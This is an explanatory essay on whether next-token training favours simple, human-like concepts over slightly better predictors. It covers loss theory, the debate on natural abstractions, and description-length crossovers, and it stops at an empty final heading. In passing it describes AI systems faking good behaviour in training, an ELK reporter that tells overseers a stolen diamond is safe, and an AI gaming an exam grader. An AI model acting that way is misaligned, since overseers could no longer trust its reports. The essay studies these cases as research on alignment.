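# Does training to predict text favour simple or human-like representations over slightly better predictors?

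## What next-token training minimises, and what it leaves open

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Developers train a model by running it on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting it to improve its predictions. They specify what the model has to predict, but not how it does so. During training, the model develops internal patterns of activity that correlate with grammar, meaning and facts about the world that the text describes.

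Training may settle on a representation of the world that is simple, or that resembles the one people have, because such representations are easy to learn. Or it may keep such a representation only until a stranger one predicts the next word slightly better. Which of these happens matters to anyone who hopes to understand or check a model by looking for human concepts inside it, and it depends first on what training minimises.

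### Tokens, parameters and the loss

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given any run of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. It does this using numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random parameter values and changes them by gradient descent. For each parameter, the software calculates whether a small increase or decrease would lower the error on the current batch of text. It then adjusts all the parameters at once in those directions and repeats the process with more text.

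The error here is the next-token loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, define it in the standard way:

next-token loss = the average, over all positions in the text, of −ln(the probability the model gave to the token that came next)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 pays −ln 0.90, or 0.105 nats. A model that gave it 0.91 pays 0.094. The difference is about 0.011 nats on that token, and this is the scale on which "marginally better" should be understood. (The same one-point rise is worth far more at the bottom of the range. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 saves 0.69 nats.)

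The loss is an average over tokens, so the significance of a 0.011-nat gain depends on how many tokens it applies to. It would be substantial on every token, but on one token in a thousand it lowers the loss by only 0.000011. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model on a held-out sample of the company's own code. If those figures are in nats, as is usual, a gain of 0.011 on every token is roughly a seventh of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As thezvi stresses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, such figures do not carry over to other text or to models that tokenise text differently.

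All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers train deployed assistants further, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

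Text is partly unpredictable. After "she opened the door and saw a", dozens of nouns could follow, and no amount of skill would settle which. So the loss has a floor above zero, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the split as an exact identity:

next-token loss = entropy of the text + the model's divergence from the text

The entropy is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, one whose probabilities matched the true frequencies everywhere. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss a model has because its probabilities differ from those frequencies. It is zero only when they match.

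If "tea" follows a context 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that predicts 60/40 has a loss of 0.63, and an overconfident one that predicts 90/10 has a loss of 0.76. No model can average below 0.61 here, so only the loss above that is due to the model. The "Paris" example therefore needs a correction. Raising a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 takes probability away from all the others, so it lowers the average loss only if the token follows such contexts more than about 90.5% of the time.

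The entropy is a property of the text, so it cancels when we compare two models' losses. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses this to show that the gap between two models' per-token losses, multiplied by the length of the document, equals the gap between their divergences from the true distribution of documents. A lead of 0.011 nats per token adds up to 11 nats over a thousand tokens, so the better model typically gives the whole document a probability about 60,000 times higher. Small differences per token are therefore not negligible when training covers trillions of tokens.

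For real language, though, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is set by the entropy of the text. It depends on how much context the predictor has, since a word that is hard to guess after three tokens may be nearly certain after three thousand. Cagnetta and colleagues could not measure the entropy by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they used the losses of trained models as upper bounds. In a collection of short children's-style stories and a set of Wikipedia articles, the bound at first fell roughly as a power law with context length. They also split the avoidable loss into two parts. One arises because a model with limited training data can use connections between tokens only up to a certain distance, and the other because it may still use the connections within that distance badly. OpenAI lists the unknown minimum among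 the drawbacks of its measure. Without that minimum, no one can say how much a different internal representation could still improve prediction.

### Equal predictions, different insides

The loss depends on a model only through the probabilities it outputs. Two models that give the same probabilities in every context therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

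A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes something about its input, such as whether a noun is plural. A latent model is the set of hidden variables and rules that the network in effect uses to make its predictions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from the history of astronomy. Kepler predicted the planets' paths from geometry, treating each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton derived the same paths from masses and forces. The two methods are nearly interchangeable for forecasting positions, but only Newton's variables extend to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated orbits, and it predicted them very well. When they then trained it a little further to output the forces on the planets,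 its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one slice of the data to another. This was a small network trained on coordinates rather than text, but it illustrates the gap between prediction and latent model.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, point out that a large enough network could reach the lowest possible loss by acting as a look-up table that stores the correct probabilities for every context. They then generated artificial text from known rules, so that they could compute the true probabilities, and trained small models until the loss had nearly reached its minimum. Models that trained beyond that point kept improving on other tasks, such as identifying hidden grammatical categories, and larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss. A simple classifier also did better using the models' internal activity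 than using the true probabilities, which are all a look-up table would provide. Their models filled in blanks instead of predicting the next token, but the point about the loss applies to both kinds of training.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show the same thing with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. They built one network by hand so that a single mechanism produces both arms of the V, and changing one weight makes both arms steeper. Networks trained in the ordinary way fitted the same V piecemeal. When both kinds were retrained on the right arm only, the hand-built network preserved the left arm much better. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) had shown a similar contrast between networks that draw the same picture.

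Exact agreement in predictions limits how much two language models can differ internally. A language model gets its probabilities by comparing a vector for the context with a vector for each token. If two such models agree exactly on every probability, and their vectors are varied enough to span the available space, then the context vectors of one are a linear transformation of the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews this result, which constrains only the last layer, and proves that it can fail when the probabilities are close but not identical. The paper constructs pairs of models whose divergence from each other shrinks towards zero while their final representations stay far apart. The construction pushes the predictions towards certainty, which ordinary text seldom permits, so it shows that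 such differences are possible but not that they are likely in practice. However, the paper also reports clearly dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well.

### What breaks the tie

Something other than the loss must therefore select among solutions that do equally well. This is called inductive bias, which means whatever makes training settle on one solution rather than another that fits the data as well or nearly as well. Gordon and DesJardins quote a 1980 definition that covers any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the examples.

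*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates a soft bias, which favours some solutions without ruling any out, by fitting a polynomial with very many terms to points on a straight line. The polynomial can pass through all the points in countless ways, most of them wildly wavy between the points. Adding a penalty that grows with the power of each term returns the fit to the straight line, which fits just as well and has the smallest penalty. If the data curve, the same polynomial uses its higher terms.

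That example had an explicit penalty, but often there is none. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) studies simplified models in which many parameter settings reach the lowest possible loss, and the training procedure itself selects among them. A weak bias is enough to break an exact tie. To favour a simple solution over one that predicts 0.011 nats better, the bias must outweigh that gain. Theorists can compare the two on one scale, for instance by measuring both in bits of description length.

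### Three meanings of "simple"

The most common candidate is a bias towards simple solutions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes the strong claim that deep networks are biased towards simple fits and that this bias grows with network size. But "simple" has at least three meanings here.

A simple representation can mean one that is short to describe. Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes the length of a program that expresses the network's algorithm in ordinary code from the number of parameters the network uses to implement that algorithm. The program's length depends on the programming language, and it is not obvious that this dependence is harmless.

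"Simple" can also mean that gradient descent finds the solution in few steps or from little data, or that each prediction takes little computation.

A rule that is short to write down can take very long to run. Cao and Vempala consider a prompt that asks for the prime factors of a large number. A method for finding them fits in a few lines (try every possible divisor in turn), but for a number with hundreds of digits it would run for longer than anyone could wait. A look-up table would be quick to consult but far too long to write down. How quickly a network learns a rule is also distinct from how short the rule is or how fast it runs. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) describes image networks trained on data with two clues to the right answer: the photograph itself and an added signal that a linear rule could read. For some placements of the signal,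 the networks relied on the photographs alone, although this gave worse accuracy on new data and arguably required a much more complicated rule.

It is best not to define "simple" as "what training was likely to produce anyway", because training would then favour simple solutions by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. Carlsmith calls simplicity in this sense "trivial simplicity".

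### Three meanings of "human-like"

"Human-like" can also mean several things. A model may contain human concepts, such as an internal pattern that tracks whether a thing is edible. It may have similar internal activity for things that people judge similar. Or it may give low probability to the words that surprise human readers.

A model's internal activity for "olive oil" could lie closer to "motor oil" than to "butter" because both phrases contain "oil". The same model might still carry a clear signal for edibility and give "motor oil" a tiny probability after "she dressed the salad with". It would then match people in its concept of edibility and in which words it treats as unlikely, but not in how it groups the phrases. The orbit predictor built by Vafa and colleagues is a real example of partial agreement, since its forecasts match a physicist's but it seems to lack the physicist's concept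 of force.

Better prediction can make a model's pattern of surprise less like a human's. A model that has memorised a widely copied software licence is almost certain of each next word, where a human reader could only guess, so its loss on that text is lower than a person's would be.

### Two extreme answers

One extreme answer is that the loss alone determines which representations a network learns. On this view, training ends at whichever representation predicts best among those a network of the given size can hold, and an advantage of 0.011 nats on a handful of tokens is enough to displace a simpler or more familiar one. The network would then use human concepts only where the best predictor happens to use them. But the loss can't determine which representation training produces when several have equal loss, so this view needs a further criterion for those cases.

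At the opposite extreme, ease of learning decides which representation the model ends up with. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and later training refines the arrangement it reaches early rather than replacing it, even if other parameter values would predict better. The final model would then depend partly on the route that training took, which researchers call path dependence, and training could indefinitely miss an available gain of 0.011 nats. The result would still not be guaranteed to be human-like, because what gradient descent learns easily may be neither short to describe nor familiar to people. The image networks that passed over a straight-line rule are a small example of this.

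## The argument over whether better prediction leads away from human concepts

AI safety researchers have long argued over positions close to these two extremes. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, expects networks trained for prediction to end up with many of the concepts people use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects their concepts to be deeply strange to us, at least where it matters most. Both write mainly on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and much of the dispute is in comment threads. The participants use "ontology" to mean a system's set of concepts, the kinds of things it divides the world into when it makes predictions.

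They care about this because it affects whether people could direct a model as well as inspect it. If human concepts can't be translated faithfully into the model's ontology, even an instruction in plain English may not pick out what its author meant. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, writes that a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world, and gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

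### Summaries that stay useful far away

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) makes a case for shared concepts but concedes that predictive power alone does not give a model human concepts in a usable form. His example is a computer model that tracks every molecule of a forest. It would predict the forest very well, and it would contain every fact about the trees, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". Anyone who wanted to find the trees would need a complicated rule for which collections of molecules count as one.

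Yet networks trained for prediction do seem to have such concepts. In some, a single neuron is active when a tree is present, and in others a particular combination of a few neurons plays that role. Wentworth points out that this happens across a fair variety of network designs and datasets, so it can't depend on anything very special about one of them. The proposed explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners, people included, converge on the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

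1. A real predictor can store and pass around only a tiny part of the detail in the world.
2. Most of that detail has no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise from everything in between swamps it.
3. What survives the noise fits into a short summary.
4. So a limited predictor that does well will use such summaries internally.
5. People are limited predictors in the same world, and their everyday concepts are summaries of this kind.
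6. So trained networks and people will share many concepts.

The exact positions of the molecules in an oak affect the air around it, but an observer across the field could use those effects only by knowing the position of every air molecule in between. The fact that an oak is still standing there remains useful at almost any distance. Wentworth calls an abstraction natural when its content depends little on what exactly counts as "far away". The molecule-by-molecule model needs no such summaries, because it passes along all the detail all the time. Wentworth did not expect any real system to have that capacity soon.

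The steps about noise and capacity support the conclusion that good predictors will use simple, compact summaries. Whether those summaries are human-like depends on the further claim that people's concepts are the same summaries, and the support for that is mostly examples. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* argues that the shared patterns depend on the learner as well as the world. Human brains, and image networks to a lesser extent, favour patterns that recur, that sit close together in space and time, and that consist of smaller patterns near one another. Both have a concept of "tree", and neither seems to have one for "head or thumb but not any other body part", though a learner that favours different patterns might. The reviewer adds that naturalness probably comes in degrees, since people can form the head-or-thumb concept if they try, even though it never comes to mind when they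 look at something.

Wentworth also extended the argument from trees to human values, and gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent those values in a simple way. In a later comment, Wentworth complained that almost every reader had missed the distinction between values and the things people care about. Things such as trees, cars and other people are probably natural abstractions. Cultures disagree much more about values than about trees, and Wentworth is far less confident that values are natural abstractions.

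With language models the physical story needs some adjusting. A model of text never meets a molecule, because writers have already thrown the molecules away. The same reviewer observes that for "human values" in the sense in which people use the phrase, nobody needs the natural abstraction hypothesis at all. A system that models language will form some concept of what people mean by the words. (The reviewer calls the ordinary use of the phrase a mess of contradictions, so this may be less comforting than it sounds.)

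### Why much lower error might need other concepts

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky wrote that the contents of GPT-3 are very likely "incredibly alien", and that little in them would translate into human thinking even if we could see past the wall of numbers. That passage asserts the view without arguing for it. A commenter under Wentworth's 2024 post who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis supplies an argument:

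1. Human concepts make up a model of the world that has a certain amount of prediction error.
2. A powerful AI will have much lower error than that.
3. Every model with sufficiently low error uses concepts very different from ours, either because it is simple in a different way or because it is very complex.
4. So a powerful AI will not do its predicting with human concepts.

On this view the AI can still understand people perfectly well. The commenter compares it to an adult listening to a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because it has evil people in it, and that replacing them with good people would fix it. The adult can follow the child's theory and even predict what the child will say next, but would never use the theory to predict what a government will do. Another commenter gives a medical example, in which people in the nineteenth century could roughly sort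 symptoms into diseases, but a better predictor would have a working model of the immune system that explains the symptoms.

Both analogies are ambiguous about whether better prediction leads away from human concepts. An adult who no longer divides people into good and evil still thinks in terms of governments, laws and lies, and a modern immunologist still takes temperatures and talks about fever. In these cases better prediction added concepts that underlie the old ones and made a few of the old ones less important, but it fell well short of replacing them all.

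The argument also concerns *much* lower error, so it does not directly apply to a gain of a hundredth of a nat. Because the entropy of text is unknown, it is unclear whether language models' error can still fall by that much.

The same commenter expects very powerful AIs to develop similar ways of modelling the world, all different from ours. Similar representations in two networks are therefore compatible with this version of the alien view, and do not by themselves show that either network's representations resemble a person's.

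### The predictor that runs on quantum fields

Several readers of Wentworth's post found the worry hard to grasp. One asked how a system that converses with people could fail to use human concepts. Wentworth replied with the extreme case of an AI that models the entire world directly in terms of quantum field theory, which describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill all of space. The AI could predict what people will do because its model contains them as patterns in the fields, but no step of the calculation would use the concept of a person. To instruct the AI in its own terms, someone would have to spell out the instruction at the level of the fields.

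The reader objected that the AI would surely switch to human concepts when it had to, just as a physicist can answer a school mechanics question without using relativity. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate by this point, asked why it would bother. The AI could simulate what follows from each sound its loudspeaker might make and choose the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict which marks on the page lead the grader to award points, without ever considering what the question means.

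A different commenter then generalised from the toy case, arguing that everyday concepts are not the most useful ones for prediction if better ones are available. A model that can represent better abstractions "will gravitate towards those", because training rewards accuracy. Given enough data and a large enough model, hypotheses about the actual physical state of the world would start to predict better than hypotheses that rely on approximations such as "belief" and "intent". This is about as close as anyone in the thread comes to saying that the training loss alone determines which concepts a model uses.

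The commenter uses an example to show why a model's representations matter even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose a model learns to predict a philosopher's moral judgements. It might do this by representing what the philosopher believes, or by tracking the sound waves in one region of the philosopher's room, or the contents of a particular computer's memory where the philosopher's works are stored. As long as the philosopher is there, all three methods give the right answers and the same loss. If the philosopher later leaves the room, a model that tracks the sound waves will go on producing output, but that output will have no connection to moral philosophy. Ordinary testing on held-out data would not catch this, because the held-out data come from the same period and sources as the training data.

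Nobody could run such a predictor. An exact description of just 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Text also would not supply the starting state of the fields, so the predictor would have to consider a vast range of possible starting states for every sentence. The commenter accepts that the computation is intractable and defends the example as a worst case. But the example then falls outside the original argument, because Wentworth had already allowed in 2020 that a predictor with unlimited capacity would need no abstractions. The quantum-field example shows that accurate prediction does not logically require human concepts, but it is not evidence of what predictors of limited size do.

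A more modest claim is much more plausible. There may be many other workable abstractions between quantum fields and everyday concepts, and a model may be able to use some that we can't. This is hard to assess, though, because the commenter doesn't give an example of one.

The commenter's main opponent in the thread, who writes as a machine-learning engineer, thinks the example confuses having alien concepts with knowing far too much about the physical circumstances behind the training data, when a model could do either without the other. The opponent calls the philosopher problem "accidental omniscience" and does not see why it would require alien concepts. Training documents also come from many different places, so a model gains little by learning the location of the server that stores each one.

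The opponent also makes a more positive argument, that training on huge amounts of English strongly pushes a model to develop a solid translation between its internal concepts and English. By Occam's razor, the concepts themselves should then lean towards those of an English speaker. The first claim is hard to deny, since a model that outputs English has to get from its internal activity to English words somehow. The second depends on training favouring solutions that are short overall. An alien world model plus a translator takes longer to describe than a world model whose parts already correspond to words, so the alien one has to predict better by enough to make up for its extra length.

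The opponent suggests that a model would pick up human approximations early, since they are an easy way to improve, and asks whether the worry is that it would lose them later through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task overwrites what it had learned for an old one. This seems not quite accurate as a description of ordinary pretraining. Forgetting is usually worst when the old data stop arriving, and in pretraining the sentences that made "belief" and "intent" useful keep arriving to the end. Anything that replaced those concepts would have to help prediction at least as well at every stage. Nobody in the thread settles whether gradient descent can get from one arrangement to the other by small steps.

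### Electrons and "easy to understand"

Yudkowsky replied under the 2024 post with a narrower position than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones in the purely predictive parts of the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions. He expects the largest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internal workings of whoever uses them.

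Unlike whether an object is an apple, whether a proof is easy to understand depends on who is reading it. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI may have no category for "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, though he adds that easiness may be a general enough concept to map onto the AI's concepts after all. He counts human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective, meaning that they depend on the mind using them.

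This is very different from his 2022 phrase, "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Another commenter noticed the contrast and could not tell whether he had changed his mind. A former colleague at MIRI recalled that in earlier years he was the more optimistic of the two about such problems, because he thought an idea like "carbon atoms in a diamond" is stable. So he may always have held something like the narrower view about physical things.

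One reader objected that a concept can be reflective for us and an ordinary fact about the world for somebody else. A scientist studying an intelligent alien species could learn, without introspection, to predict what the aliens find easy to understand and what they value. A second reader argued that efficient predictors of human behaviour should contain human values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting people as if they pursue goals takes little computation. Even the gap between what people say they value and what they do would be worth representing, since people use their stated values to model themselves.

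Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky's comment about eighteen months later and accepted that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally in the way a human does. Wentworth thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any system that has to predict humans, but was not confident of it. Their views on this example are fairly close. Yudkowsky had guessed that they disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at a chosen target, even when the right concept exists inside it. Wentworth did not expect present training methods to manage that either.

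### Predicting a person and thinking as a person does

The exchange about "easy to understand" depends on the distinction between a system that thinks in order to predict a person and one that thinks by predicting a person.

As a commenter in the thread points out, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a model predict the wrong answers students give. The model could find the right answer by any method, however strange, and then estimate which mistakes are common. Its calculation is about the students and needs some representation of their habits, but the rest of it need not resemble anything a student does.

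A model that has to judge whether a bridge will hold might work out, step by step, what an engineer would conclude, and give that as its answer. It would then be answering a question about steel by predicting a person, using the engineer's concepts.

Next-token training clearly rewards reasoning that helps predict what people write, since people wrote most of the text. It rewards reasoning as the writer did only where that is the best method the network can manage, which may happen often in a small model and less often in a large one. So a pattern of activity that tracks fear, for example, may be there only to describe frightened characters, much as a good actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill.

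*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a well-known problem in which a predictor does not share human concepts. A vault holds a diamond, and the predictor uses footage from the vault's camera and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The predictor and its human overseers both use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, but their variables differ. The humans have a variable for the diamond's location, which can be "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack", for example. The predictor may instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Translating between the two is simple here, because one only has to search the points for the diamond and see which of the humans' values fits.

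The developers then add a second component, the reporter, which answers questions in human terms. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator looks up the diamond's location in the predictor and converts it into the human variable. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so their training loss is identical. If a thief later fakes the camera feed well enough to fool any viewer, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The developers therefore need to avoid the human simulator, although it reasons more like a person. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the loss favours the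 human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

This work assumes the mismatch as a test case, though people sometimes cite it as support for the view that better prediction leads to alien concepts. Its method is to look for any coherent situation in which a training strategy would fail, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues think that a realistic, messy predictor would do some reasoning of this kind among much else. A commenter under Wentworth's 2024 post quotes their picture of a deeper mismatch, in which people reason about rigid bodies and fluids while the AI reasons about atoms. The vault case shows that if a model's concepts differ from ours, its good answers to questions we can check won't reveal the difference. The tie arises in training the reporter, and the report leaves open whether next-token training would produce a mismatched predictor.

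### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the insides of neural networks, conjectured that as models become more capable, they become harder for people to interpret, then easier, then harder again. If so, both camps could be right, but at different levels of capability.

Very simple models are easy to interpret, since a person can see everything that a formula with three inputs does. Somewhat more capable networks are harder to interpret because they are more complex than such a formula but lack the capacity to represent concepts cleanly. One neuron might respond partly to dogs and partly to carpets, for example. With more capacity the concepts become clearer, and near human ability many of them match ours. The conjecture is that beyond that point networks learn concepts that work better than ours, and people can follow less and less of what the networks do.

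The curve is a guess about shape, with no units and no estimate of how far past human ability the second fall begins or how steep it is. It is also unclear where a language model would sit on the curve. People are not good at guessing the next token, so a model can pass them at that task well before it matches a good doctor at diagnosis. The second fall might already have begun if it depends on ability at the training task, but if it depends on understanding the subject of the text, it would come later and at different times for different subjects.

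### What each side should expect to find

Everyone in the dispute expects a capable model to talk fluently about human concepts, so fluency isn't evidence for one side over another. Their predictions differ about the model's internal representations.

If Wentworth is right, researchers should find simple internal counterparts for everyday concepts, such as a neuron or a direction, in networks of different designs trained on different data. These counterparts should persist as the loss falls, so a model with twice the capacity should still represent "tree", perhaps with finer distinctions within it. Concepts like "head or thumb" should be rare or hard to extract.

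If better prediction leads away from human concepts, counterparts to those concepts should become harder to find inside models as the models improve, or translations between the two should become longer and less reliable. More of a model's predictive success should depend on internal activity that nobody can describe briefly. In Wentworth's account of the alien view, interpretability tools would find at best weak correlations that generalise poorly, and better tools would not fix this. Early evidence is harder to use if Olah's curve is right, because models would then become easier to interpret up to roughly human ability, whichever side is right about what happens beyond that point.

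Yudkowsky's narrower position is the hardest of these to test, because it already accepts that a model may share human concepts such as "electron". Finding a clear representation of "tree" or "edible" in a model therefore does not count against it. Neither does finding one of "easy for people to understand", if the model uses it only to predict how readers will respond. The test would be whether a model applies something like this last concept to its own work, and whether its concepts of action match ours less well than its concepts of objects do.

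People already disagree about how to score the results. A commenter in the 2024 thread thought the question was nearly settled in Wentworth's favour, because Anthropic and OpenAI had extracted large numbers of features from their models and most of the reported ones looked like obvious human concepts. The first author of OpenAI's paper disagreed, counting a feature as explained only if a person could follow a stated procedure to predict when it would and would not be active. Most features failed that test. Another commenter noted that the extraction had missed a lot, since replacing part of GPT-4's internal activity with 16 million features made the model predict only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. If GPT-4 had alien concepts, they might well be in the part that was missed, and the list of recognisable features would look the same whether or not they existed.

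## When a small gain in prediction outweighs a simpler model: the theory

According to the Occam's razor argument from the LessWrong thread, an alien world model has to predict better to make up for the added complexity of its translator into English. The argument doesn't quantify how much better, which depends on how much text there is to predict.

### The crossover

Imagine a learner that has to send its training text to someone else in as short a message as possible. It can send a model first and then use the model's predictions to compress the text, because a token with a high predicted probability needs only a short code. The minimum description length principle says that the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

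total length = description length of the model + n × loss per token

Here n is the number of tokens in the training text. The model's length counts once, while the second term grows with every token. Both terms must be in the same unit before we add them, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

Take a simple model with description length K₁ and loss L₁, and a more complex one with a larger K₂ and a smaller L₂. The totals are equal when K₁ + nL₁ = K₂ + nL₂, which gives the crossover:

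n* = (K₂ − K₁) / (L₁ − L₂) = extra complexity / loss advantage

The simple model gives the shorter message when there are fewer than n* tokens, and the complex model does when there are more. The unknown entropy of the text cancels here too. If the two losses are equal, the simple model gives the shorter message for any amount of text.

Suppose the complex model is 1,000,000 bits longer, or about 693,000 nats, and its predictions are better by 0.001 nats per token. Then n* is 693,000 / 0.001, or about 693 million tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens. With a training set of ten trillion, the complex model would be ahead after less than 0.01% of the text. Over the full ten trillion tokens, an advantage of about 0.00000007 nats per token would justify the extra million bits.

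The same calculation applies to the translator. If it took a billion bits (125 megabytes), the alien model would need an advantage of about 0.00007 nats per token over ten trillion tokens to offset that length. Nobody knows how long such a translator would be. But for a learner of this kind, Occam's razor does very little to favour human concepts over anything that predicts better across all kinds of text.

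A gain in prediction counts for much less when it applies only to a rare subject. A gain of 0.011 nats on one token in a million averages 0.000000011 nats per token, and would take about 63 trillion tokens to outweigh a million extra bits. Training could therefore easily favour the simple model on rare subjects, even if it favoured the better predictor everywhere else.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the network's parameters, and gives more weight to the settings that predict the data well. This penalises complex solutions, even though the procedure has no explicit term for description length. A solution that works only when many parameters have very precise values occupies a tiny region of the space of possible settings, so it starts with little prior probability.

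Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives the size of this penalty. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use its central formula, which for the region around a solution is

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

The symbols are:

- **n** is the number of training samples, and log is the natural logarithm.
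- **L** is the solution's average loss on those samples.
- **The free energy** is minus the log of the region's total weight, which is found by multiplying each setting's prior probability by the probability it gives the data and adding up over the region. Lower is better. A region whose free energy is 10 nats lower is about 22,000 times more probable.
- **λ** is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity.

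λ describes how quickly the volume of nearby settings with loss within ε of the solution's loss shrinks as ε shrinks. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If a model has one parameter, w, and the extra loss is w², the settings within 0.0001 of the minimum loss span a width of 0.02, and λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, the loss is flatter near the minimum, the width is 0.2, and λ is 1/4. The flatter solution works with less precise parameters, so it counts as simpler. In a textbook statistical model, where every parameter has its own effect, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, λ can be far lower because many parameters can change together without affecting the output. Carroll and colleagues describe λ as an effective parameter count.

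The penalty grows with log n because more data can reveal smaller errors in the parameters, so the solution needs more precise values. The loss term grows faster, in proportion to n. A more complex solution therefore overtakes a simpler one when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (loss advantage)

If λ is larger by 50 and the advantage is again 0.001 nats per sample, the right-hand side is 50,000 and n is about 670,000. The log of 670,000 is about 13.4, so the penalty is 50 × 13.4, or 670 nats, which equals the gain from 670,000 samples at 0.001 nats each. The crossover is about a thousand times earlier than in the description-length example because the difference in complexity is about a thousand times smaller. If λ were larger by a million, the crossover would come at about 24 billion samples, which is still a small part of ten trillion tokens if each token counts as a sample.

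The formula omits smaller terms, and Carroll and colleagues assume these cancel when they compare two solutions. If the terms don't cancel, the estimate is least reliable when n is small.

### When networks give up a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real networks switch solutions where the description-length formula predicts. They trained small networks to judge whether a coloured handwritten digit was below 5. In one version of the task, the colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time, while the shape always did. Colour is much easier to learn, but the best predictor that uses only colour has a loss of 0.56 nats per picture, while one that reads the shapes perfectly has zero loss.

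In another version, the digit's shape indicated the right answer only 85% of the time, and colour alone was useless. Each picture also had a watermark, a column of pixels along its right edge in one of 100 random patterns. Half the patterns meant that red digits were high and green ones low, and the other half meant the reverse. A network that memorised what all 100 patterns meant could combine the watermark with the colour and get every answer right.

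The formula needs a description length for each solution. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training a network on a few examples, using it to predict the next batch, then repeating this with a new network trained on all the examples so far. The description length is the total loss in excess of the network's final loss, summed over the examples. If the loss starts 0.5 nats above its final value and falls to it in a straight line over 1,000 examples, the total is 250 nats. By this measure, a solution is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, whether or not it is short to write down.

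They then trained fresh networks on training sets of different sizes. To find out which cue a network used, they shuffled one cue at a time among the test pictures and measured how far accuracy fell. In the first version, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the second, they relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark when they had enough. Across all the variants they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and they needed more data to switch from shape to the watermark when there were more watermark patterns. The idealised learner switches cues all at once, whereas the networks used a mixture of cues around the switching point.

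A person would use shape as the cue. So more data first moved the networks towards the human rule, then away from it once something else predicted better. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over human concepts, since each would be right over a different range of data.

The experiment differs greatly from language modelling, though. The gains were around half a nat per picture, hundreds of times larger than the 0.001 in the worked examples, and the networks had only two hidden layers. Marty and colleagues also measured complexity by training the same kind of network on each cue separately. So their result shows that a network's learning speed on each cue alone predicts which cue it will use when both are present, but not that networks favour short programs.

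### Which distinctions are worth representing

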